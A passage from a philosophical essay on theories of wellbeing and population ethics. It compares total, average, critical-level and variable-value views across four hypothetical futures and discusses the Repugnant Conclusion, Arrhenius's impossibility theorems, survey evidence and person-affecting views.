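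Another objection is that a list could include goods that mean nothing to the person who has them. The philosopher Peter Railton thought it would be "intolerably alienated" to suppose that what is good for someone might fail to engage him. For example, if a theory held that serving in a particular social role was good for people, it would imply that someone who loathed every minute of that role was doing well.

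Fletcher avoids this by choosing goods that already include caring about something. Nobody can have a friend without feeling affection, or achieve anything without aiming at it. Hooker instead accepts that an unwanted good can benefit someone. He imagines a woman who resents a relationship she did not choose for years, until she realises that it is one of the most significant things in her life. He thinks the relationship was good for her all along, and would have been even if she had never realised it, although her distress was also a real loss.

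Much of the appeal of Hooker's example seems to come from the woman's change of heart. If she had resented the relationship until she died, it would be much harder to believe that it had been good for her. On Hooker's view, a designer of minds could make a being that fared well by having wisdom and relationships it rejected. On Fletcher's list, the designer would have to make beings that care about the good things in their lives. Fletcher adds that even if something would be good for you, other people may have no right to force it on you. This limit protects people who already exist, but a designer cannot avoid choosing what a new mind will care about.

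### Desires made to order

Desire theorists avoid alienation more directly, because on their view nothing can be good for you unless you want it. But getting what you want can be good for you even if you never know you got it. Hooker describes an amateur sleuth who spends the last five years of her life investigating a child's disappearance and dies wrongly believing that she has solved the case. A hedonist has to say that her mistake did not make her life go worse, since it never affected how she felt, while a desire theorist can say that she was worse off because she failed at what mattered most to her.

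Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* sets out one objection to desire theories, which is that we want friends because friendship is valuable, and wanting them isn't what makes it valuable. Philosophers have made the same point by imagining people who want a saucer of mud, or who want to count all the blades of grass along a street, for no further reason. Getting these things might give them pleasure, but Hooker doubts that it would benefit them in any other way.

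Such desires are rare in humans, so a desire theorist can treat them as curiosities, but a designer of minds could make them common. A mind that wants only for someone to press a red button is already easy to satisfy, but a designer could go further and build minds that passionately want seven to be a prime number. Their desire would be fulfilled from the moment they existed, without anyone having to act, so the only resources needed would be those for running a mind capable of wanting something.

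If the value of a future is the sum of its fulfilled desires, weighted by their strength, a future of these minds could be better than any of the four futures, and the minds would not need to enjoy themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention such beings, whose preferences are all satisfied but who have little positive experience. They also consider digital beings that people own and that want to do their work. On a desire theory, a mind that longs to sort invoices has an excellent life if it sorts them all day. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that owning such a being might still be wrong. A desire theorist can agree, but must explain the wrong by something other than the worker's welfare.

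The usual way to deal with bad desires is to idealise them, which means counting only what you would want if you knew all the relevant facts and thought clearly. This works well for someone who wants to drink from a glass because he doesn't know it contains poison. But the mind that wants seven to be prime has made no mistake. It could learn everything about music and friendship and remain indifferent to both, just as a person can learn all about stamp collecting and still not want any stamps. A designer could even test each type of mind and build only those whose desires would stay the same after idealisation.

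A stricter theorist could ask what the mind would want if it also appreciated what is worth wanting. That would exclude the desire about the number seven. But it would also mean that some things are worth wanting whether or not anyone wants them, as objective list theorists claim.

The desire theorist could instead object to where these desires come from. Hooker says that if Jack controlled Jill's choices by controlling her value judgements, she would lack autonomy, and perhaps desires planted by someone else do not count. But Jill could have formed her own views without Jack's interference, whereas a new mind has no earlier views for its designer to override. Besides, nobody chooses their first desires. Some of ours come from evolution, and others are instilled on purpose, as when parents teach a child to love music.

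The parents still differ from the designer, because their child can grow up and give away the piano. A desire theorist could therefore count only the desires of minds that can question and change them. This seems the most promising version of the reply. It would exclude minds that their makers had locked into a single desire, and it would probably make satisfied minds take more resources to create. But it would still include a mind that could change its desires and, after reflection, was content to keep caring about the number seven.

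### When nothing needs doing

Technology could also change what is available to people with ordinary desires. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what gives life a point in a "post-instrumental" world, where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, says that Bostrom separates two versions of the problem. In one, "shallow redundancy", machines take over paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by developing a leisure culture with more room for art, sport, nature, games and conversation.

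"Deep redundancy" goes further, because even self-improvement no longer takes effort. Tiny robots could condition your body while you slept, and machines could edit a new language into your brain. The Independent quotes Bostrom as saying that parents might be "slightly harming" their child whenever they did some of the parenting themselves.

In the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom describes purpose as something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's abilities. He compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. People get up because they have rent to pay and children to feed, and it is unclear what would structure their days if a machine did everything better. They need not be bored, since a technology that can install a language in someone's mind could presumably install contentment too.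 But an objective list theorist would still ask whether these contented people have lost something that was good for them.

Pleasure would survive, and there could be far more of it. Bostrom thinks people dismiss it too quickly and that it might turn out to be the single most important thing. He adds "experience texture", the rich mental content that comes with the pleasure, such as the beauty or truth someone is contemplating. Knowledge would survive on Hooker's list, because he thinks wisdom that someone stumbles on can benefit her. On Fletcher's list, someone who wakes up knowing physics may have gained very little, since she hasn't achieved anything. Whether knowledge deserves its own entry seems a minor question today, but it would affect how such a civilisation educated its children.

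Friendship is harder to judge. A machine may eventually give better advice than your friends do. But affection is for a particular person, and meeting someone wittier doesn't usually make us want to replace our friends. Several of the purposes Bostrom describes depend on this. For example, people could make gifts by hand to express affection. *Arena Magazine's A Solved World* also mentions the "gift of purpose", in which a friend needs you personally to do something. A machine can't do it for you, because your doing it is part of what your friend wants.

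The future of achievement depends on what makes an achievement valuable. Hooker, following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, holds that long and difficult achievements are more significant than narrow and easy ones. If difficulty is what matters, people can create it by adopting what Bostrom calls artificial purposes. A golfer who carried the ball to the hole wouldn't be playing golf, because the goal includes a restriction on the means. People could similarly set themselves many goals that rule out help from machines. In chess, computers have been better than any human player for decades, but winning a championship is still an achievement.

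Turning achievements into games doesn't work so well for medicine. Suppose a doctor wants to spend thirty years finding a cure that a machine could find this afternoon. Her search would be as difficult as any in history, but patients would die while she made it. Letting them die would be terrible, but if she asks the machine, she achieves nothing. Some achievements are valuable largely because somebody needed the result, and a game can't preserve that value.

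Hammerton reports that Bostrom also considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that producing value in the world is a crucial part of a meaningful life. People whose efforts are entirely redundant can't do that. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough for them to love and appreciate the good things around them, since they would have better opportunities to do so than we do. Hammerton finds this account of meaning plausible, but complains that Bostrom neither defends it systematically against its rivals nor explains how to weigh a loss of meaning against richer experience.

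A list theorist has the same difficulty with the weights but can describe the change more simply. Achievement would be limited to the kinds that don't depend on anyone's needs, while pleasure and autonomy could grow. That might well be a good exchange. Curing disease, for example, would be worth it even if it made every doctor's life a little emptier.

Arena Magazine objects that Bostrom considers only how humans would fare, although any humans who lived to see such a world would change. They might stop wanting to be useful, for instance. Losing that desire would remove their frustration, but it wouldn't show that being useful had never been good for them. If it did, we could make any loss harmless by removing the desire for what was lost.

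### Adding up the goods

List theorists can disagree with hedonists about what makes a life good and still prefer the same future. Suppose that friendship, knowledge and achievement add 12 to the welfare of each person in Rich lives, on top of 8 from pleasure. Each life is then worth 20, twice as much as a life in Uniform bliss. But Rich lives has only 1,000 people, so its total is 20,000, while the total for Uniform bliss is still 100,000. Even Vast and modest has a much higher total than Rich lives, at 80,000.

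This is because one rich life uses as many resources as ten blissful ones. To make Rich lives the better future, each life in it would have to be worth more than 100, so the other goods would have to add more than 92. A list theorist could insist that they do, but then losing a tenth of your friendships, knowledge and achievements would be worse for you than losing all the pleasure in your life, which is hard to believe. So adding items to the list does not by itself rule out mass-produced pleasure, because any theory that sums welfare will favour whatever kind of life produces the most welfare from the same resources.

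Another possibility is to discount pleasure in lives that contain nothing else. Hooker argues that each good benefits a life less when the life already has plenty of it. Someone with many achievements and no friends would benefit enormously from a first friendship, and less from another achievement. The same reasoning could reduce the value of the tenth unit of bliss. However, Uniform bliss would rank below Rich lives only if 10 units counted for less than 2, and ordinary diminishing returns don't obviously reduce the value that much.

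Hooker also mentions, only as a possibility, that some passive pleasures are lexically inferior to other goods, so that no amount of them would be worth choosing over a significant amount of friendship or knowledge. He is discussing the goods within a single life. If the idea also applied across a whole population, it would put Rich lives ahead however many blissful beings there were. But that requires the much stronger claim that one person's friendships could outweigh the bliss of any number of other beings.

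### Pleasure in something worthwhile

A hybrid theory can exclude mass-produced pleasure without such weights. On a strict version, a person benefits only from enjoying worthwhile things, so neither the pleasure nor the worthwhile thing benefits her on its own. The value of the combination need not equal the sum of the values of the pleasure and its object, an idea philosophers call organic unity. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz holds a related view, on which well-being consists in the successful pursuit of worthwhile goals.

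The beings in Uniform bliss enjoy nothing but the bliss itself, so the strict hybrid gives them no welfare at all. The results differ sharply from those of a simple sum:

| Future | List goods, simply summed | Pleasure counts only in something worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform bliss | 100,000 | 0 |
| Rich lives | 20,000 | Up to 20,000 |
| Vast and modest | 80,000 | 0 |
| Wild world | 2,000 + 100,000*w* | Up to 2,000 for the people, plus or minus something for the animals |

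The hybrid figure for Rich lives is a maximum because people also enjoy things that aren't worthwhile, and some of their achievements may give them no joy. Still, any figure above zero ranks Rich lives above Uniform bliss.

Many people will find the zeros too harsh. Hooker asks us to imagine Ajay, who has some success at worthwhile things and then discovers a drink that he can savour each night before bed. Hooker thinks the drink makes Ajay's life slightly better, even if it has nothing to do with his goals. Raz had already considered this sort of case, and thought that enjoying the sun on a beach adds nothing to your well-being unless such pleasures fit the way you live, as they do for a beach bum. Hooker seems right about Ajay, whose evenings are more pleasant and no worse in any other way.

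A less strict hybrid theory can allow that Ajay's drink does him some good. In a doctoral dissertation, Fanciullo (2020) develops what he calls objective hedonism, on which how much we benefit from enjoying something depends partly on its worth. Pleasure in things that aren't worthwhile could then count for a little. But if such pleasure kept more than a fifth of its ordinary value, Uniform bliss would score more than 20,000 and again rank above Rich lives. So anyone who wants to reject Uniform bliss on these grounds has to think that Ajay's drink does him very little good.

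A designer who accepted the strict hybrid could also look for the worthwhile thing that takes the fewest resources to enjoy. Suppose each blissful mind took all its pleasure in understanding one beautiful mathematical proof. If this doubled the resources each mind needed, there would be 5,000 minds, with a total welfare of 50,000. The designer could use five times as many resources per mind as in Uniform bliss before the total fell to that of Rich lives. Raz would object that admiring a proof is not pursuing a goal, and a theorist could also require several goods at once, but each new requirement has to come from some view about what is worthwhile. The hybrid rules out pleasure that isn't taken in anything, but it doesn't by itself require lives with marriages, quarrels and universities.

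Animals are a harder case for the strict hybrid. It implies that a cat's pleasure in sleeping in the sun does it no good, because the cat isn't enjoying knowledge, achievement or friendship. But almost nobody thinks that an animal's pain is bad only when it concerns something important. If we count the pain and ignore the pleasure, Wild world could look horrifying. Suppose the average animal has 1 unit of pleasant experience over its life and 0.8 of unpleasant experience, so that *w* is +0.2. On a simple sum, Wild world scores 22,000 and narrowly beats Rich lives. If we leave out the animals' pleasures, it scores −78,000.

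The hybrid theorist could say that pleasure counts on its own for beings incapable of anything better. The pleasures of the cat and of human babies would then count. But this would also restore the full value of Uniform bliss, whose inhabitants may be incapable of anything better too.

Widening the idea of what is worthwhile is more promising. Lambs chasing each other are using their bodies and playing with real companions, and a ewe caring for her lamb is doing something good of its kind. The beings in Uniform bliss have no companions and do nothing. A hybrid theorist can therefore value much of what animals enjoy and still assign no value to Uniform bliss, though the sleeping cat remains a problem. But if a lamb's play is worthwhile enough to make its pleasure count, a designer could fill the future with engineered lambs that play all day, and they would probably need far fewer resources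 than people.

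## Number and quality of lives: total, average and critical-level views

If the value of a future is the sum of the welfare in it, Uniform bliss can still beat Rich lives even with a longer list of goods. Someone who finds that result hard to accept can keep the list and question whether welfare should be summed. One alternative is the average view, which judges a future by how well its inhabitants do on average. Another is the critical-level view, which counts a life in a future's favour only if the life is better than some minimum. These rules disagree about whether a civilisation should prefer many lives or good ones, and each has consequences that most people find very hard to believe.

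### Four formulas

Let *n* be the number of beings who ever live and *m* their average lifetime welfare. On the total view, the value of an outcome is *n* × *m*. The reasoning is that a good life is a good thing, so more good lives are better. The formula needs a zero point for welfare, which philosophers usually place at the level where a life becomes worth living.

On the average view, the value is just *m*. If one country has twice as many people as another, and people in both are equally well off, we wouldn't normally say the larger country is doing twice as well. The average view extends this way of judging countries to the whole of history.

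Critical-level views also sum welfare across lives, but they subtract a constant *c* from the welfare of each life, so the value of *n* lives with average welfare *m* is *n* × (*m* − *c*). On these views, a life has to be more than barely worth living for its creation to make the world better. If *c* is 1, a being with a welfare of +10 adds 9 to the value of the outcome, while a being with +0.2 subtracts 0.8, even though its life is good for it.

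Variable-value views, which Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng developed in the 1980s, are a compromise between the total and average views. Greaves explains that an extra happy person seems more worth adding when only ten others will ever live than when there are already 100 billion. A population's value is its average welfare *m* multiplied by *g*(*n*), where *g* rises with the number of beings *n* but levels off towards a ceiling. One such function is *g*(*n*) = 1,000*n*/(*n* + 1,000), which rises almost one for one at first, is 500 when there are 1,000 beings, and never reaches 1,000. Variable-value views therefore value small populations roughly as the total view does, and rank very large ones almost entirely by average welfare.

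### Scoring the four futures

The table applies each formula to pleasure alone. Only the order within a column matters, because the columns use different scales.

| Future | Total | Average | Critical level of 1 | Variable value (ceiling of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform bliss | 100,000 | 10 | 90,000 | 9,091 |
| Rich lives | 8,000 | 8 | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| Vast and modest | 80,000 | 0.2 | −320,000 | 200 |
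| Wild world | 800 + 100,000*w* (−49,200 to +50,800) | About −0.49 to +0.51 | −149,300 to −49,300 | About −487 to +502 |

Uniform bliss comes first in every column. It has ten times as many beings as Rich lives, and each has more pleasure, so it is better in both number and quality. A critical level above about 10.2 would put Rich lives ahead, but only because both futures would then have negative value and Rich lives would have fewer lives counting against it.

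Combining these formulas with an objective list changes this result. Suppose that friendship, knowledge and achievement raise each of the rich lives to 20. The total view still favours Uniform bliss, but the average view now favours Rich lives by 20 to 10, and the variable-value view does so by 10,000 to 9,091. A critical-level view favours Rich lives only if its critical level is almost 9 or higher. At that level, a person with all the pleasure of someone in Rich lives but no friends would make the world worse by existing. An objective-list theorist who wants to avoid mass-produced bliss may therefore do better to change how welfare adds up than to add items to the list.

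Vast and modest changes rank the most between views. It comes second on the total view because 400,000 small amounts of pleasure add up to a large one, but it drops well below Rich lives on the average view, where the number of beings no longer helps. With a critical level of 1, each being falls short by 0.8, and the large population multiplies the loss. Any critical level above about 0.18 puts Rich lives ahead, and any above 0.2 makes Vast and modest worse than an empty planet. On the variable-value view, the order depends on the ceiling, which the formula sets at 1,000. Any ceiling above about 43,000 would put Vast and modest ahead of Rich lives, and it is hard to see what could justify one ceiling over another.

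Wild world's rank depends on *w*, which is unknown. On the total view, it beats Rich lives if the average animal has more than 0.072 units of pleasure. But with a critical level of 1, it is worse than an empty planet even if wild animals enjoy their lives as much as the range allows. That seems a strange conclusion about a forest full of contented animals. A defender of the critical-level view could set a lower level for animals than for people, but would need a reason that didn't apply equally to the simple beings in Vast and modest.

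### The Mere Addition Paradox

Many people will think that the total view obviously overrates Vast and modest. In 1984, Derek Parfit showed that it is surprisingly difficult to avoid this kind of ranking, even for someone who has never accepted the total view. His argument, the Mere Addition Paradox, works with the numbers in the four futures if we consider only pleasure:

1. Start with the 1,000 people in Rich lives, who each have +8. Now suppose that 399,000 other beings also exist, somewhere far away, and that each has +0.1. The original people are exactly as well off as before, and the newcomers have lives worth living. So the enlarged population is not worse than Rich lives.
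2. Compare the enlarged population with Vast and modest. Both contain 400,000 beings. The enlarged population has a total of 47,900 and is very unequal, while Vast and modest has a total of 80,000 and everyone in it is equally well off. So Vast and modest is better.
3. Therefore, Vast and modest is not worse than Rich lives. If it were, Rich lives would be better than Vast and modest, which is better than the enlarged population. Rich lives would then be better than the enlarged population, and the first step denies that.

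The first step relies on the Mere Addition Principle, which holds that adding lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make an outcome worse. The result is stronger if the original people rise from +8 to +8.1 when the newcomers arrive. The enlarged population then seems *better* than Rich lives, since everyone who was already there has gained. Its total is still only 48,000, so Vast and modest is better still, and therefore better than Rich lives.

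The same argument, with larger populations and lower welfare, leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. According to this conclusion, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members have lives barely worth living. The total view implies this directly. Ten billion people at +8 have a total welfare of 80 billion, so any population of more than eight trillion people at +0.01 would be better.

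Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, describes an even less attractive result, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, any population of excellent lives is worse than some population that combines any given number of terrible lives with enough lives barely worth living. For example, adding 7,000 beings in agony, at −10 each, to Vast and modest lowers its total from 80,000 to 10,000, which is still more than the 8,000 in Rich lives.

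Arrhenius points out that someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion by giving suffering more weight than happiness. However, extra weight only increases the number of mildly pleasant lives needed to outweigh the suffering. If suffering counted ten times as much, the 7,000 beings would subtract 700,000, and another four million beings at +0.2 would more than make up for it. Ruling out the Very Repugnant Conclusion this way requires the far stronger claim that no number of mildly pleasant lives can compensate for enough agony.

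### What the alternatives cost

Most ways out of the paradox reject its first step. Some philosophers reject it because they think possible people have no claim to exist, and others because they think further lives of the same kind add less and less value. The average, critical-level and variable-value views also reject it, because they all imply that adding the 399,000 newcomers can make things worse. But it is difficult to explain how, when the newcomers are either glad to be alive or have no view about it, and nobody else is affected.

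The average view can count adding a miserable life as an improvement. In a world of ten people who are all at −100, adding an eleventh at −90 raises the average to about −99. On this view the world is now better, although the only change is one more person whose life is almost pure suffering. The view can also favour adding miserable lives over adding happy ones. Adding 10,000 beings at +1 to Rich lives lowers the average from 8 to about 1.6, while adding 100 beings at −10 lowers it only to about 6.4, so adding the miserable beings is better on this view.

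Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion, the claim that adding people with negative welfare to a population can be better than adding people with positive welfare to it. Variable-value views imply it too. With a ceiling of 1,000, Rich lives scores about 3,300 after we add the 100 tortured beings and 1,500 after we add the 10,000 happy ones. But these views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because a population at +0.01 can never score more than 10, however large it is.

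Critical-level views avoid the problem of the eleventh miserable person, since adding anyone with negative welfare always counts as a loss. But they also imply the Sadistic Conclusion. With a critical level of 1, adding everyone in Vast and modest to Rich lives would reduce value by 320,000, while adding 1,000 beings in agony at −10 would reduce it by only 11,000.

A lower critical level reduces this problem but brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion. With a critical level of 1, just over nine million beings at +1.01 would be better than Uniform bliss. Whether that is repugnant depends on how good a life at +1.01 is. If it is fairly good, a huge number of such lives might well be better than a small number of wonderful ones. But then many lives below the critical level will also be fairly good, which makes it even harder to believe that creating them is worse than creating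 people who suffer. Greaves describes this as a dilemma in choosing the level.

One response is to replace the critical level with a critical range, so that one population is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as well at every level in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 1, neither Rich lives nor Vast and modest is better, because Vast and modest scores higher at 0 and Rich lives scores higher at 1. Many people may welcome this result, since they feel unable to rank the two. Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, objects that the view leaves far too many populations unranked. Uniform bliss is clearly better than 1,000 beings in agony at −10. But if we add 130,000 beings at +0.2 to Uniform bliss, it scores −14,000 at a critical level of 1, compared with −11,000 for the beings in agony. The population of blissful and mildly pleasant lives is therefore not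 better than the population in agony, even if none of the blissful or mildly pleasant lives contains any pain.

One can accept mere additions and still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The philosopher Theodore Sider devised a formula, Geometrism, only to show that this is possible. It ranks people with positive welfare from best off to worst off and gives each a little less weight than the one before. Suppose each person's weight is the previous person's divided by 1.1, and that Jim has a welfare of 100 and Bob has 20. Together they score about 118. If both had 61, their total welfare would be higher and equally shared, but they would score only about 116. Geometrism therefore blocks the second step of the paradox by favouring inequality even when it leaves people with less welfare overall, and hardly anyone thinks this is an improvement.

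### Distant and long-dead lives

Averages also depend on lives that nobody can affect. Parfit illustrated this with ancient Egypt. If the Egyptians were very well off, they raise the average for all of history, and a child born today is more likely to fall below it. On the average view, whether a couple would make the world better by having a child could therefore depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were.

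A population axiology is separable if lives that exist in both of two outcomes, with the same welfare in each, make no difference to which outcome is better. The total and critical-level views are separable because those lives add the same amount to both outcomes and cancel out, but the average and variable-value views are not.

Suppose there are *N* unaffected beings with an average welfare of *b*, and a civilisation adds *n* beings with an average welfare of *m*. The overall average is then *b* + *n*(*m* − *b*)/(*N* + *n*). If *N* is much larger than *n*, the denominator is almost the same for every future the civilisation could choose, so the average view ranks those futures approximately by *n*(*m* − *b*), which is the critical-level formula with a critical level of *b*.

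In the table, the average view ranks Rich lives far above Vast and modest, but the table assumes that no beings ever exist outside each future. If a billion other beings also lived, with an average welfare of 0, Vast and modest would rank higher, as it does on the total view, but if their average were +5, Rich lives would again rank higher. An average over all sentient beings would include every animal that has ever lived, and if those animals' average welfare was close to 0, the average view would rank new futures almost exactly as the total view does.

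In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), Tarsney and Thomas show that many other non-separable views also converge on some additive view when the unaffected population is large enough. This removes much of the practical appeal of non-separable views, because people who reject the total view often hope to avoid the conclusion that creating an enormous future population matters more than almost anything else. If the universe already contains enough lives that our choices can't affect, a non-separable view may imply the same conclusion.

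Letting the value of a life depend on other lives is not always absurd. Someone who thinks that an exact copy of a mind adds little has to care whether the original exists, perhaps in another galaxy. The Egyptian case is much harder to defend because the Egyptians' happiness seems irrelevant to whether a child's life is worth adding.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

After rejecting both the total and average views, Parfit hoped that someone would eventually find a satisfactory alternative, which he called Theory X. Arrhenius has since proved six theorems that seem to rule it out. The one he presented in 2011 uses five conditions, which in plain words are:

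- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: it can be acceptable to make one person slightly worse off if this gives enough other people excellent lives instead of barely good ones.
- Non-Elitism: it can be acceptable to make one of the best-off people slightly worse off if this raises enough worse-off people to the same level.
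- Weak Non-Sadism: some number of people with some level of negative welfare would be so bad an addition that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good.
- Weak Quality Addition: whatever population already exists, adding some group of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some group of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

According to the theorem, no population axiology satisfies all five conditions. Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority each allow a small loss to one person in return for gains to many others. Over repeated trades, these losses can add up and turn an excellent life into a terrible one. A long enough chain of trades leads to a ranking that contradicts the other conditions, even though each trade looks reasonable.

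The total view fails only Weak Quality Addition, because enough barely good lives can outweigh any terrible ones. The average and critical-level views fail Weak Non-Sadism. Greaves notes that every known theorem of this kind includes a condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion or something close to it, so anyone willing to accept all such conclusions can reject that condition in each theorem. In this theorem, they would have to accept a conclusion very much like the one about the 7,000 beings in agony.

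The theorem does not determine which condition to give up. The philosopher Simon Knutsson denies that population ethics is as hopeless as people often claim, and attributes part of the disagreement to whether happiness can counterbalance the suffering of others. People who think it can't will reject General Non-Extreme Priority, because that condition allows excellent lives for some people to compensate for slightly worse suffering for someone else. They won't see the theorem as a paradox, but many others will find it hard to believe that no amount of happiness could make up for one extra pinprick.

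The theorems still apply if welfare isn't the only value. Each condition compares populations "other things being equal", so a defender of forests still has to rank two futures that contain the same forests. Non-consequentialists face a similar problem. Greaves reports that Arrhenius has proved matching theorems about which outcome people ought to choose, without assuming that any outcome is better than another. Denying that "better than" is transitive doesn't help either, since Arrhenius's *Population paradoxes without transitivity* shows how to prove the theorems without that assumption.

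A more promising reply is to reject the theorem's assumption that we can get from any level of welfare to any other in a finite number of slight steps. Thornley explains how a lexical view can do this by giving each life two scores, the first for higher goods such as autonomy and meaning and the second for lower goods such as sensual pleasure. Lives are ranked by the first score, and the second only breaks ties. No number of extra days could then make the oyster's life as good as Haydn's. The same scoring would put Rich lives ahead of Uniform bliss if friendship and knowledge are higher goods.

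Thornley doubts that lives differ so sharply, though such a difference would settle the dispute between the two futures. A long series of lives could begin with Haydn's and get slightly worse at each step until it ends with the oyster's. If a lexical view ranks every pair of populations, it implies that somewhere in this series a single life is worth more than any number of the slightly worse lives next to it. The alternative is that many populations along the way can't be ranked. Thornley also proves versions of the theorem for choices under risk. These replace a slight loss with a slightly higher chance of a loss, so they don't need the assumption about slight steps and apply to lexical views as well.

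He does not think this shows that the total view is best, because views on which enough good lives can outweigh anything also need an awkward boundary between lives that improve a population and lives that make it worse. If that boundary is exact, the pain of two extra hangnails could move a long and eventful life across it, so that adding many such lives would be terrible instead of wonderful.

### How much the Repugnant Conclusion should count

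If every theory of population ethics has some terrible implication, the Repugnant Conclusion may be less damaging than it first seemed. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a joint statement by 29 philosophers and economists, argues that implying this conclusion should not by itself disqualify a theory. Greaves, MacAskill and Ng all signed it. The signatories agree only on this point; some think the conclusion is true, while others are unsure or doubt that it makes sense. Their agreement still matters because so much of the field has consisted of attempts to avoid the conclusion.

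Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, argue that our reaction to the Repugnant Conclusion comes from bias. For example, we may misjudge the value of eight trillion lives, just as we may misjudge the value of a billion years as an oyster. If so, the reaction is poor evidence about which population is better.

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested how people without philosophical training make these judgements. They ran nine online experiments in the United States with 5,776 participants in total. Most experiments used a happiness scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (neutral) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable).

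One experiment tested the first step of the Mere Addition Paradox. Its 482 participants compared a civilisation of 1,000 people, all at +100 or all at −100, with one that contained the same people plus 1,000 others at less extreme levels. They answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger one). When the additional people were at +10, the average answer was 2.7 among participants told to follow their gut reaction and 3.4 among those told to think carefully. Both groups of participants therefore tended to think that the happy newcomers made things worse, even though the instructions said that the newcomers and the original people would never meet.

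The participants also tended to think that a world of 1,000 miserable people at −100 would be better if it also contained 1,000 others at −90. Most philosophers reject the average view because it has this implication, which many participants seem not to have noticed. When Caviola and colleagues asked in general terms whether it is bad for more unhappy people to exist if they are less unhappy than average, participants typically said that it is. About a third of the participants in the unhappy version contradicted themselves in this way.

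Another experiment, with 461 participants, used a case closer to the Repugnant Conclusion. Participants chose between 1,000 people at +100 and a larger but less happy population. They preferred 100,000 people at +90 to the smaller group, and were roughly indifferent when the 100,000 people were at +70. At +50, they preferred the smaller group, even when the larger population was a billion. Careful thought again moved the answers towards the total view, but did not reverse this preference.

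These results fit neither the total nor the average view. They look more like a variable-value view, as does the result of a third experiment, in which 369 people thought it much better to add a happy person to an empty world than to a world that already held ten billion neutral people. But participants' difficulty with the task could explain some of the pattern. In the experiment with the billion people, Caviola and colleagues excluded 159 participants who misunderstood what 0 meant on the scale, most of whom thought someone at 0 would be extremely unhappy. Reinstein, who summarised two expert evaluations of the research, calls it a strong start but thinks it needs follow-up before anyone can be confident about what people in general believe.

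The preference for 1,000 people over a billion gives some support to those who blame our reaction on bias. People at +50 are halfway to the greatest bliss imaginable, so the participants can't have been objecting to lives barely worth living. They may have cared only about the average, or hardly noticed the difference between a thousand and a billion. If the same thing happens when people reject the Repugnant Conclusion, their rejection is little evidence about the value of drab lives. This explanation works less well for the Very Repugnant Conclusion. We can be horrified by 7,000 beings in agony without grasping a huge number, and anyone who wants to dismiss that horror has to argue that we fail to appreciate the value of 400,000 lives at +0.2.

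## Whether possible beings have a claim to exist

On the total view, creating a happy person improves the world in the same way as making an existing person happier. Many people think these are very different, because if nobody settles a distant planet, the people who might have lived there never exist and so don't miss out on anything. Jan Narveson summed up this attitude in the 1970s by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

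Philosophers call views of this kind person-affecting. The idea behind them is that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Thornley argues against all of them in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, but admits that there are intuitions on both sides. When a couple decides not to have a child who would have been happy, nobody is worse off, so the decision seems to have no victim. But the child's life could have contained the joy, knowledge and love that make our own lives worth having.

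### The asymmetry

Hardly anyone is neutral about making miserable people. If a couple knew that any child they had would spend its whole life in agony, they would have a very strong reason not to have one. The procreation asymmetry combines this judgement with Narveson's neutrality, holding that we have reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones.

Critics say that these two claims are inconsistent. If a child's misery counts against creating it, its happiness should count in favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a reply by the philosopher Melinda Roberts, who holds that a loss matters morally only if the person who incurs it exists in the outcome where it occurs. The miserable child's loss therefore matters, while the loss to a child who would have been happy but is never created does not. This makes the asymmetry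 consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the missing happiness matters, because Roberts denies that it does.

The asymmetry also seems to imply that humanity should die out. If it doesn't, some of the billions of people born in future will have terrible lives. Their misery would count against the future and everyone else's happiness would count for nothing, so an empty future looks better. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, thinks this argument fails because it assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is always bad. He tests the assumption with outcomes like these, where the numbers give each person's welfare:

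| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 | Never exists | Never exists |
| Modest | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Mixed seems better than Modest, because Csaba gains 4 and Beom-seok loses only 2. If adding good lives is neutral, Modest is not worse than Alone, so Mixed can't be worse than Alone either. But Mixed only adds one bad life and one good one to Alone, so the good life must offset the bad one, even though adding a good life was supposed to be neutral.

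John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", which is part of his reason for rejecting neutrality. It can also prevent a benefit to one person from making an outcome better. Suppose Afryea's welfare would rise from 5 to 6 if Beom-seok also existed, with a welfare of 1. An outcome in which both had 5 would be better than that, but on the neutral view even this outcome is no better than Afryea living alone at 5. So the outcome in which she gains is no better than her living alone either. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can therefore avoid concluding that humanity should die out, but may also be unable to say that its survival would be better, whatever else survival brings.

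### The non-identity problem

Person-affecting views run into trouble when a choice determines who will exist. In an example of Parfit's, a community must decide whether to use up its natural resources. Suppose depletion would raise everyone alive today from 80 to 85, but people two centuries from now would live at 30 instead of 80. The argument against person-affecting views goes like this:

1. A policy on this scale changes whom people meet and when they conceive. A different sperm and egg make a different person, so after two centuries everyone alive under depletion would be someone who would never have existed under conservation.
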